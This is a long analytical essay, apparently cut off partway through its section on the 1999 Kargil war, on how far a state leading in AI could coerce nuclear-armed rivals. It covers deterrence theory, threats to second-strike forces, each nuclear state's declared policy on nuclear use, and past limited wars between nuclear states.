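# How far an AI leader could coerce nuclear-armed rivals without threatening their vital interests

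## Why nuclear weapons limit what an AI leader can demand

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Since the late 1950s it has limited how far the major powers press one another, whatever the gap in their wealth or conventional arms. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could soon put unusual strain on that restraint. An AI leader, a state whose AI capabilities are well ahead of every rival's, might come to produce more, invent more and spy more effectively than any other country. But some of its opponents will be nuclear rivals, states that could strike back with nuclear weapons even after being attacked. Such a rival may be a tenth as rich as the leader and years behind in technology, and still be able to destroy the leader's largest cities. The leader therefore can't simply take what it wants, and the question is how much it can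 get through pressure that stops short of provoking nuclear retaliation.

### The terms

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what another state does. Compellence is coercion meant to make a state do something or give something up. The strategist Thomas Schelling coined the term in the 1960s to distinguish this from deterrence, which is meant to keep a state from acting. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to back down publicly. Denial means withholding or taking away a capability, and it works without the target's consent. For example, a leader that stops selling advanced chips to a rival doesn't need the rival to agree, though the rival can still retaliate.

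A vital interest is something a state values enough to risk nuclear war over. A red line is the point, stated or unstated, past which a state would answer pressure with force or nuclear escalation. It may lie well below the nuclear threshold, the level of conflict at which the state would use nuclear weapons. A rival's nuclear threat is serious because of second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

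Decisive strategic advantage is the strongest term in the debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The holder he had in mind was whoever first built a superintelligent machine, or the machine itself. He tied the idea to a "singleton", which Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes as a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency.

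Later writers applied the term "decisive strategic advantage" to states, so they had to account for nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a state as having this advantage if it can get its way indefinitely across all levers of power. Under this definition, the state must also first reduce the harm it expects from a retaliatory attack below the level it would find unacceptable. An AI leader with ten times its rival's income therefore has no such advantage while the rival's nuclear-armed submarines are still at sea.

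### A ladder of demands

What an AI leader might want from a nuclear rival runs from things states haggle over every year to things they have fought wars for:

1. Better tariff terms and wider access to the rival's market.
2. Adoption of the leader's technical standards, for instance in telecoms equipment.
3. Acceptance of sanctions, meaning that the rival puts up with frozen assets and trade bans and doesn't hit back.
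4. The loyalty of third countries, which drop the rival as a supplier, lender or ally.
5. Limits on the rival's own AI, such as a ceiling on its chips, its data centers or the models it trains.
6. Territory.
7. The survival of the rival's government.

Territory and regime survival are plainly vital interests, and nobody expects a nuclear war over tariffs. People disagree about demands between these extremes, partly because the size of a demand matters as much as its kind. Sanctions are a nuisance if they cost a rival one percent of its income, but they start to look like an attack on the government if they empty the shops and split the ruling party. A rival's stake in third countries also varies. China has far more at stake in Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory, than in a distant trading partner.

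Demands that a rival limit its own AI are the hardest to classify as threatening its vital interests or not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the matter as one of survival in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be a severe national security emergency, so superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in ...". But they predict that superpowers would respond by sabotaging the leading AI project, which is far less drastic than a nuclear launch. Patell and Guest think a government that feared for its country's survival might risk nuclear escalation to keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. They add that such a government would have to believe that AI can provide this advantage at all, that the leader is on course to get it, and that the leader would use it to crush others.

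There is good reason to doubt that leaders would reach that point easily. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview published by 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that states know what nuclear war looks like but know much less about life in a world where somebody else has won the AI race, or whether it would be so bad. If that's right, the position of this rung depends on what the rival's leaders expect from AI, and it could rise as those expectations change, even if the AI leader asks for nothing new.

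A rival might also use nuclear weapons over stakes lower than regime survival. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes simulations run with AI models in which nuclear first use tended to come when a side faced defeat in a regional war, well before its state was in danger of collapse. The author's tabletop exercises also suggested thresholds that were "critical but not existential". These results are weak evidence about how a government would respond to sanctions or a chip embargo, because the scenarios were wars and no real leader's survival was at stake.

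### The balance of nerves

In the same interview, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argued that there is a limit to how far a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival. They argued that starting a nuclear war is suicidal if both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning each can absorb an attack and still devastate the other. The stronger side's extra warheads and wealth don't change that, so it can't count on using its full strength.

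Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when neither side can safely fight to the finish, disputes are decided less by the balance of power than by which side cares more about the outcome and which will run the higher risk of nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy calls this the balance of nerves. A state cares most about its territory and the survival of its government, and on those matters it will normally care more than the outsider pressing it. If the outsider keeps pressing, the state can take steps that make nuclear war, or a nuclear accident, more likely. The outsider has less at stake and should give way first, which limits what it can gain through coercion.

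Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side puts the harm of a nuclear war at 100, and that the rival values its government's survival at 50 while the leader values toppling it at 5. The rival does better to hold out as long as the chance of war is below 50%, but the leader does better to stop once it passes 5%. Doubling the leader's GDP changes neither threshold. If the dispute is instead over a tariff schedule worth 1 to each side, neither will accept more than a 1% chance of war over it, so nuclear risk hardly affects the bargaining and the richer side's ordinary advantages can decide the outcome. On this argument, nuclear weapons limit how far the leader can push a rival, but leave it considerable room to coerce over lesser interests.

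An AI leader's room to coerce a rival depends on which forms of coercion the rival can credibly threaten to answer with nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear forces, summarizes the views of a skeptical school that includes Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. These scholars question whether a nuclear threat is credible unless the other side has already launched a significant, direct attack on the threatening state's territory. Carrying out the threat against an opponent with a secure second strike would probably bring ruin, so it sounds like a bluff. If the skeptics are right, a rival's arsenal protects it from little beyond the most severe coercion, and an AI leader has most milder forms available. This objection applies less to Winter-Levy's version of the threat, in which the rival only has to take steps that might escalate out of control, without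 promising a deliberate strike.

Winter-Levy's main example is Russia. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates (the gap is much smaller after adjusting for local prices), and US conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States has had limited leverage on issues Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. His other example is North Korea, which is even poorer. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce nuclear powers through economic, informational or cyber means, Winter-Levy called the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against them "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

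That verdict is a specialist's judgment, not a count of cases, and there are two problems with relying on it too heavily. First, the claim is qualified: nuclear states resist on issues they care about "sufficiently". If the only evidence that a state cared sufficiently is that it refused to give in, the claim can't be wrong. It needs some independent sign, specified beforehand, of what a state would fight for.

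Coercion also often fails against countries without nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy himself cites Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted a far more technologically advanced American military. Those defeats support his broader point that technological power doesn't translate directly into political power. But they make it harder to attribute Russia's resistance to its nuclear weapons, because a determined Russia might have resisted without them.

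The argument also fits compellence better than denial. A resolute rival can refuse to hand over a province, but resolve alone will not get it chips that the leader has declined to sell. Nuclear weapons can restrain denial only if the rival threatens to raise the risk of war over the loss, and that threat may not be believable on the middle rungs.

### Ways around nuclear weapons

Some writers think an AI leader might gain power over nuclear-armed rivals in ways that nuclear weapons would not deter. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without there ever being a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. Forethought, a research organization, argues that growth may keep accelerating once AI can do most work, and that a leader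 that stopped its technology from spreading could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output without acting aggressively toward anyone. In related arguments, the leader makes many small gains that add up before a rival resists. Amodei's and Forethought's proposals are both tentative. Amodei allows that such takeovers may not be feasible, and Forethought deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily, which is the main question when a rival has nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies may bypass nuclear deterrence to some extent, but he still expects a state that can devastate the leader's cities to constrain what the leader does.

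### If the second strike fails

Nuclear weapons limit what an AI leader can demand only if rivals keep a working second strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) leaves deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, they say, the world is in grave danger whoever wins, because countries will take large risks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

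Lalwani describes three ways to undermine a rival's second-strike capability. The leader could find and destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the rival's launch orders. Or it could build missile defenses strong enough that the rival's threat to retaliate is no longer credible.

Specialists disagree about whether AI will make any of these possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that the AI leader's military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains how lower production costs could weaken deterrence. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs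 $10 million. The attacker can then build missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. But if AI automates the leader's engineering and the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, while the lagging rival still pays $1 million per missile, the leader can outbuild it. Pimpale applies similar reasoning to satellites that hunt submarines and mobile launchers. However, the interceptor example assumes a hundredfold fall in costs, while his own forecast for the mid-2030s is a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile.

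Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the ability to launch a second strike will probably survive. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that misses one submarine has failed, and nobody can rehearse the attack beforehand. Decoys, netting over roads and faster mobile launchers can be cheap countermeasures, and none of them requires the defender to match the leader's AI. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly concludes that AI will speed up the contest between those hiding weapons and those hunting them, and will help both sides.

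The dispute is older than today's AI. Two prominent scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. AI adds the possibility of much faster change. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Navies would then face a century's worth of new science every decade, while their submarines are designed to serve for several decades. They offer this as an illustration and consider the technical uncertainty too great for numerical estimates.

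The leader can also gain if a rival's second strike is only partly eroded. Most academic specialists think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would be nearly worthless, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating. US policy has long rested on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. In the invented example above, cutting the leader's expected harm from 100 to 20 would raise the risk it could accept from one in twenty to one in four. The rival could accept a risk of one in two to preserve its government, so it would still outlast the leader on that issue, but not on a demand it valued at 20.

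## What nuclear states say would justify nuclear use

Most nuclear-armed states have published some account of when they might use nuclear weapons, which specialists call declaratory policy. The balance-of-nerves argument needs independent evidence of a state's priorities, and declaratory policy is the obvious place to look for it. An AI leader deciding how hard to press a rival would first check whether the rival's policy limits nuclear use to responses to armed attack, which would exclude sanctions and export controls. It would then check how much harm the rival must suffer before a nuclear response becomes possible.

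### Russia's two wordings

Russia's policy is among the most detailed. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an attack threatened "the very existence of the state". *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) contrasts this with the version Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, under which a conventional attack need only create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

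On paper, that is a large change. Russia could lose a border province and still exist, so an invasion on that scale arguably would not have met the 2020 test but could meet the 2024 one. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows what "critical" means, though. The change also has a partial precedent in Russia's military doctrine of 2000, which allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression in situations critical to national security. Later versions narrowed the condition to threats to the state's existence.

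In its official English text, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) treats a critical threat as grounds for nuclear use only if it comes from aggression "with the employment of conventional weapons". An embargo that wrecked Russia's economy would not meet this condition, however badly it limited the government's freedom of action.

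Under a separate clause without that requirement, Russia may consider nuclear use after "actions by an adversary affecting" critical state or military infrastructure, if disabling it would disrupt a nuclear response. This seems to cover cyber attacks on command networks. *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an unofficial translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, uses "a strike" instead of "actions", which would make a cyber attack harder to include. But the Russian noun, *vozdeystviye*, ordinarily means something closer to "effect" or "influence", which favors the ministry's broader wording. An AI leader that disabled these networks with a cyber attack could meet a stated condition for nuclear use, perhaps by accident if the networks also served conventional forces.

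Russia's nuclear policy lists ten military risks that nuclear deterrence should "neutralize", and an adversary's missile defenses appear twice, once in general and once for systems in space. But the policy does not include them among its conditions for nuclear use. If an AI leader built the cheap interceptors that Pimpale describes, it would be doing something that Russia says its arsenal exists to deter, but it would not have met any of those conditions.

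The 2024 revision expanded this list to include attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory, "including blocking access to vital transport communications". The most likely example is Kaliningrad, a Russian region separated from the rest of the country by Lithuania and Poland. The list also includes attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities, which might include a cyber attack on a nuclear power plant or a chemical works. Under the text, such risks can "evolve into" threats of aggression, so listing them is a warning about where a crisis could lead.

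Russia's new policy also treats an attack on Russia by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state participates in or supports it. A leader that gave a smaller country weapons or AI-assisted targeting could fall under this provision even if its own forces did not fight. Kimball notes that the policy came days after reports that President Biden had authorized Ukraine to fire US-supplied missiles deeper into Russia, which Ukraine then did without provoking a nuclear response.

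Russia's nuclear policy does not mention sanctions in either its conditions for nuclear use or its list of risks, even though Russia revised it while under some of the heaviest sanctions ever placed on a major economy, including bans on advanced chips. The revised policy does mention large military exercises near the border. It refers to economic measures only as one of the tools Russia itself uses for deterrence.

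### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan, by contrast, has reportedly included economic pressure and subversion among its grounds for nuclear use. It has published no full doctrine. The best-known account comes from two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, who visited the country and reported in early 2002 what Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai had told them. Kidwai then ran the Strategic Plans Division, the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal. By their account, Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed and India did any of the following:

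1. Conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory.
2. Destroyed a large part of its land or air forces.
3. Strangled it economically.
4. Pushed it into political destabilization or created large-scale internal subversion.

India could cross the last two thresholds without sending troops into Pakistan. The physicists' examples of economic strangling were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus, the river system that irrigates most of Pakistan's farmland. Both are far harsher than a tariff or a ban on chip sales. The fourth threshold is more open-ended, because a government under pressure can easily blame unrest at home on foreign agents.

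This is a second-hand report of a conversation more than twenty years ago. India and Pakistan had massed troops on their border at the time, so Pakistan had good reason to sound easily provoked. Later statements fit the report but don't confirm it. Kidwai has said publicly that Pakistan has no policy of no first use, which would be a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy used them first. When India suspended the treaty on sharing the Indus in April 2025, Pakistan's National Security Committee said Pakistan would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war and respond with the full range of its national power, but it didn't mention nuclear weapons by name.

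Kidwai also told the physicists that Pakistan aimed its weapons solely at India. The thresholds show that a nuclear state can regard strangulation and subversion as threats to its survival, but they don't establish that Pakistan would respond the same way to pressure from a distant AI leader.

### China and India

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. Its latest white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, repeats that pledge and China's promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Read literally, the no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response to anything an AI leader might do short of a nuclear attack, even bombing China's missile silos with conventional weapons.

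Few American officials take China's no-first-use pledge literally. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Chinese strategy probably includes a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks that threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces or their command systems, or that do damage comparable to a nuclear strike. It also judged that Beijing would probably consider nuclear use if defeat over Taiwan gravely endangered Communist Party rule. This is an opponent's assessment, but Chinese military writing gives it some support. A 2004 textbook for China's missile forces discussed threatening to lower the nuclear threshold if a conventionally stronger enemy endangered targets such as nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. Officers were at least considering exceptions, though a textbook isn't national policy and China still maintains the pledge.

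India made a similar promise in 2003 but kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. It said it would retaliate massively for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. In 2019 the defense minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the no-first-use policy would depend on circumstances. Neither country's declared policy mentions economic pressure, cyber attack or subversion as grounds for nuclear use.

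### France, Britain and North Korea

France's arsenal protects its "vital interests", which French presidents deliberately leave undefined. They usually say that the core of these interests is the country's territory, its population and the free exercise of its sovereignty. In 2006 Jacques Chirac suggested that the interests France must protect might also include strategic supplies and the defense of allies, and he spoke of intolerable blackmail as well as aggression. This is the closest any Western nuclear power has come to extending nuclear deterrence to economic pressure. Chirac did not indicate how severe the pressure would have to be.

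On March 2, 2026, Emmanuel Macron announced the largest change to French nuclear policy in decades. He ordered more warheads, ended publication of the stockpile's size, and offered European allies "forward deterrence", under which they could join nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president still decides alone what counts as a vital interest and whether to use the weapons. Macron's changes may widen the area that France's deterrent covers, but they don't extend it to any new kind of pressure.

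Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense, including the defense of its NATO allies, and it too is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them. It promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Since 2021 it has reserved the right to review that promise if chemical or biological weapons, or emerging technologies with a comparable impact, make it necessary. This suggests that British officials think a new technology could do as much harm as a weapon of mass destruction. The reservation doesn't directly affect a nuclear-armed AI leader, because the promise covers only non-nuclear states.

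North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces has the widest terms. It allows nuclear use in five situations:

1. An enemy attacks with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.
2. An enemy attacks the state's leadership or its nuclear command, with or without nuclear weapons.
3. An enemy makes a fatal military attack on important strategic targets.
4. North Korea needs to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in it.
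5. A catastrophic crisis threatens the existence of the state and the safety of its people.

For the first three conditions, North Korea need only judge that an attack is imminent. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The fifth condition doesn't require an armed attack, so a blockade or a foreign-backed uprising could meet it if the leadership thought the state was about to fall. Israel, the remaining nuclear-armed state, does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and so declares no threshold.

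### The United States from 2018 to 2026

Most recent US administrations have each published one nuclear posture review setting out the country's policy. The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all said, in nearly the same words, that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend the "vital interests" of the country, its allies and its partners. They differed over what might count as an extreme circumstance.

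The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that deterring nuclear attack is "not the sole purpose" of nuclear weapons. It says the extreme circumstances for considering nuclear use could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. In a U.S. Department of War briefing transcript, an official presented this as a clarification of long-standing policy, but Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, treats it as a departure from the Obama review. Either way, the policy signaled to other governments that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on American power grids might bring a nuclear response.

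The Biden administration kept the option of using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack, but described it more narrowly. Its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) refers to "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" and leaves out the 2018 examples. The administration considered promising no first use, or declaring that the sole purpose of the weapons was to deter nuclear attack. It rejected both because competitors were developing non-nuclear means of doing strategic-level damage, to which some allies were particularly vulnerable. It also named a new extreme circumstance, a near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states. All of this language concerns attacks and wars, and no natural reading of it covers a trade embargo or a cutoff of rare earths.

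The second Trump administration chose not to write a formal posture review. Liang reports that Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told senators in March 2026 that he thought the first term's declaratory policy (what the US tells other countries to expect) was "very good". Colby's office and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, began a "nuclear strategy review" that will feed into the president's employment guidance, the separate instruction on which military planners base nuclear war plans.

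The Pentagon had not published the new guidance by late November 2026, and Colby has said it will not release the review publicly. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), he told a conference in Omaha on August 5 that he had "no announcement of any kind of change" in policy. He and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) adds that, by law, Congress must receive a summary of changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect. On November 24, two Democratic senators urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans, which *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) still called "reported".

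The review's known contents come from officials' remarks and an NBC News report. NBC reported that the review will emphasize shorter-range, lower-yield weapons for a regional war with China or Russia. It will also reportedly put less weight on damage limitation, the effort to destroy or intercept enough of an enemy's weapons to blunt its retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that Colby, speaking in Omaha, argued for nuclear options tied to American interests that are in some cases "non-existential". He also said that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate", since both have nuclear weapons.

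Liang found little indication of whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or respond to one. Colby's later testimony, published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), refers to options for deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency". That suggests a response, but the phrase is vague. In 2022, Colby co-wrote a report recommending plans for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defense industry.

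None of these accounts mentions sanctions, technology controls or subversion. They matter here mainly because they show how American officials view the balance of resolve. In a speech, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby (2026) warned against assuming that this balance would favor the United States, since "in many plausible contingencies, the opposite may be true", especially close to an adversary's territory. Smaller nuclear weapons are partly meant to make threats believable where the United States has less at stake. If they did, an American AI leader could press a rival harder in a regional dispute than the stakes alone would allow.

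### The policies compared

The table below marks a form of pressure as "explicit" if a state has said that it, or any non-nuclear attack on the same target, could justify nuclear use. "Implied" means that broad wording could cover it, or that the state lists it among the dangers its nuclear forces are meant to deter. "Absent" means that nothing in the declared policy can reasonably be read to cover it. Some of these markings are judgment calls, particularly for France and North Korea.

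| State and policy | Blockade or sanctions | Cyber attack on nuclear command systems | Cyber attack on civilian infrastructure | Subversion | Technology denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2024 | Implied for blockade, absent for sanctions | Explicit in the official translation | Implied for hazardous facilities | Absent | Absent |
| Pakistan, as attributed to Kidwai, 2002 | Explicit for blockade, implied for crippling sanctions | Absent | Implied if it strangled the economy | Explicit | Absent |
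| China, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| India, 2003 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| France, 2006–2026 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Britain, since 2021 | Absent | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| North Korea, 2022 | Implied if the state's existence is at risk | Explicit | Implied | Implied if the state's existence is at risk | Absent |
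| United States, 2018 | Absent | Explicit | Explicit | Absent | Absent |
| United States, 2022 | Absent | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |

No state has declared that it would use nuclear weapons because another country refused to sell it technology. This matters because withholding chips and models is the pressure an AI leader could apply most easily. By contrast, even states with broad and vague policies tend to treat interference with their nuclear command systems as possible grounds for nuclear use, because the rest of the deterrent might not work without those systems.

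### Why states keep their thresholds vague

If a state announces a precise threshold for nuclear use, its opponents know how far they can safely go. For example, if Russia said it would consider nuclear use once sanctions had cost it 20 percent of its GDP, an AI leader with good economic models could aim to keep the loss at 19 percent. If the threshold is vague, the leader has to leave a margin for error, which protects interests the state might never actually fight for. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* gives "complicating adversary decision calculus" as one aim of US policy, and Russia lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence.

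Leaders also want to keep their options open. If an opponent crosses a clear red line, the government that drew it must either carry out its threat or lose credibility in the next dispute. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this the commitment trap. A vague policy lets a president treat a damaging cyber attack as intolerable in one crisis and as a nuisance in another. Vagueness may also be honest, because a cabinet can't know in advance how much economic damage it would endure or what it would believe about the attacker's intentions.

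Nuclear states also stay vague about when they would use nuclear weapons because of their allies. American and French leaders want Poland, Japan or Germany to believe that an attack on them might bring a nuclear response, but they don't want to promise one in every case. In October 2022, Macron said in a television interview that a nuclear strike on Ukraine or its region would not directly affect France's fundamental interests. Critics complained that he had told Russia too much, and that "the region" might include NATO members.

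Vague thresholds for nuclear use are dangerous if an opponent guesses wrong about where they lie. The same 2022 review that praises complicating an adversary's calculations also warns that the United States might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold" for an adversary's nuclear use. An AI leader applying pressure through many channels at once would run this risk repeatedly.

### Why declared policy is weak evidence

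These policies permit nuclear use without requiring it. Russia "reserves the right", the United States "would only consider", and in both countries the president makes the decision. Even when detailed plans exist, leaders may not carry them out. Colby told the Omaha audience that some existing US options were so disproportionate that political leaders would probably refuse to use them.

States can also make declarations they don't mean. A state that would never fight over a blockade can gain by hinting that it might, so its hints look much like sincere warnings. Promises of restraint can be insincere too. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, but Warsaw Pact exercise documents found in East German archives after the Cold War described early nuclear strikes in Europe.

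A rival's declaration that it would risk nuclear war might barely change a careful observer's estimate of whether it would. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI leader sees a 10 percent chance that a rival would risk nuclear war over a blockade. The leader also thinks a rival willing to take that risk would be 80 percent likely to say so, and an unwilling rival would be 60 percent likely to bluff. If the rival makes the declaration, the leader should raise its estimate from 10 percent to about 13. If the rival stays silent, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent. In this example silence is more informative than a threat, because a rival willing to take the risk would probably have said so.

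Russia's 2024 nuclear policy doesn't list technology denial or sanctions as grounds for nuclear use. This is some evidence that Russia wouldn't use nuclear weapons over them, since it was already subject to both and had a motive to threaten. China's policy doesn't list them either, but this is much weaker evidence. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it can't list non-nuclear grounds for using them without abandoning that promise. We can therefore infer almost nothing from its policy about how far it would go over chips.

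## Limited wars between nuclear states: the Ussuri River, Kargil and the 2025 India-Pakistan conflict

How nuclear states have responded to past provocations is better evidence of their limits than their public statements. *Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center working paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, counts only three cases of serious, deadly hostilities between nuclear states: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. In each case one side killed the other's soldiers or bombed its territory, which is far more provocative than an embargo, but neither side used a nuclear weapon.

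### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of limited wars between nuclear states in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". If two states both have a second-strike capability, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war. But this stability makes small fights safer to start, because each state knows the other will be reluctant to turn them into nuclear ones.

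The idea predates Snyder. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, traces it to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. Snyder was less sure of the idea than many people who cite him. He thought the fear of gradual escalation might deter small attacks too, though he expected this effect to be weaker than the one that made limited war more likely.

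Robert Jervis put more weight on that second effect. He restated the paradox in 1984 but concluded that it wouldn't make conventional war more likely in practice, because an attacker could never be sure of keeping the fighting under control. *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), also by Jervis, illustrates the point with the Cuban missile crisis. When President Kennedy heard that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Neither government had wanted the flight, and either might have misread it. Jervis therefore argued that a state can't safely use a local military advantage to drive an opponent out of places the opponent cares deeply about.

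Jervis and Snyder disagree about how far leaders trust nuclear deterrence to hold during a conventional war. An attacker that trusted it completely would use as much conventional force as it found useful, up to the other side's nuclear threshold. An attacker with doubts would fight for small stakes, hold back its best forces and try to end the fighting early.

### The Ussuri River, 1969

On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed and killed a group of Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. The island had no strategic value. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) argues that Mao Zedong wanted to deter a Soviet attack by teaching Moscow a "bitter lesson" that China would fight. The Soviet Union had been building up its forces along the border, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia and then claimed a right to intervene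 in other socialist countries.

Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression. On March 15 the two sides fought on the island again with much larger forces, and more clashes followed along the border over the next few months. Moscow repeatedly offered talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. State Department analysts noted one such threat in an unofficial Soviet radio broadcast in March, according to a document in the National Security Archive.

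China dismissed the early threats. Its leaders began to take them seriously after August 27, when Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a preemptive strike on China. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport on September 11, and China agreed to border talks. But by mid-October, Mao and his colleagues suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The talks opened two days later, and the crisis subsided.

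Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, probably rightly, but the threats only got China to attend a negotiation. The two governments reached no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). China held Zhenbao in practice from the autumn of 1969, and a 1991 border agreement confirmed that the island was Chinese. A Hoover Institution essay concludes that neither side gained anything meaningful. That seems a little harsh, since China kept the island, but an attack meant to make China safer had led within months to the threat of a nuclear strike.

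The clashes are a poor fit for the paradox, which assumes that both sides can retaliate. China had tested its first nuclear weapon only five years earlier and had little confidence in its arsenal. It relied on its huge army and the prospect of a long war to deter the Soviet Union. Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons made China either bolder or more cautious in deciding to attack. Because China could not count on its arsenal to retaliate, the success of the Soviet threats is weak evidence of how they would work against a state with a secure second strike.

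### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil that Indian troops had left because of the cold. Pakistan claimed the men were Kashmiri militants. By the time India discovered them in May 1999, they held positions overlooking the highway that supplied Indian forces in Ladakh and on the Siachen Glacier.

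Pakistan's Kargil operation was an attempted fait accompli, a quick and limited seizure that leaves the victim to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger fight to reverse it. It works if the victim decides the ground isn't worth the fight. Pakistan's planners expected the heights to be nearly impossible to retake. They also expected fear of nuclear war to keep India from attacking elsewhere and to lead foreign governments to step in and freeze the new positions. Pakistan could then bargain over Siachen, which India had itself seized in 1984, and revive international interest in Kashmir.

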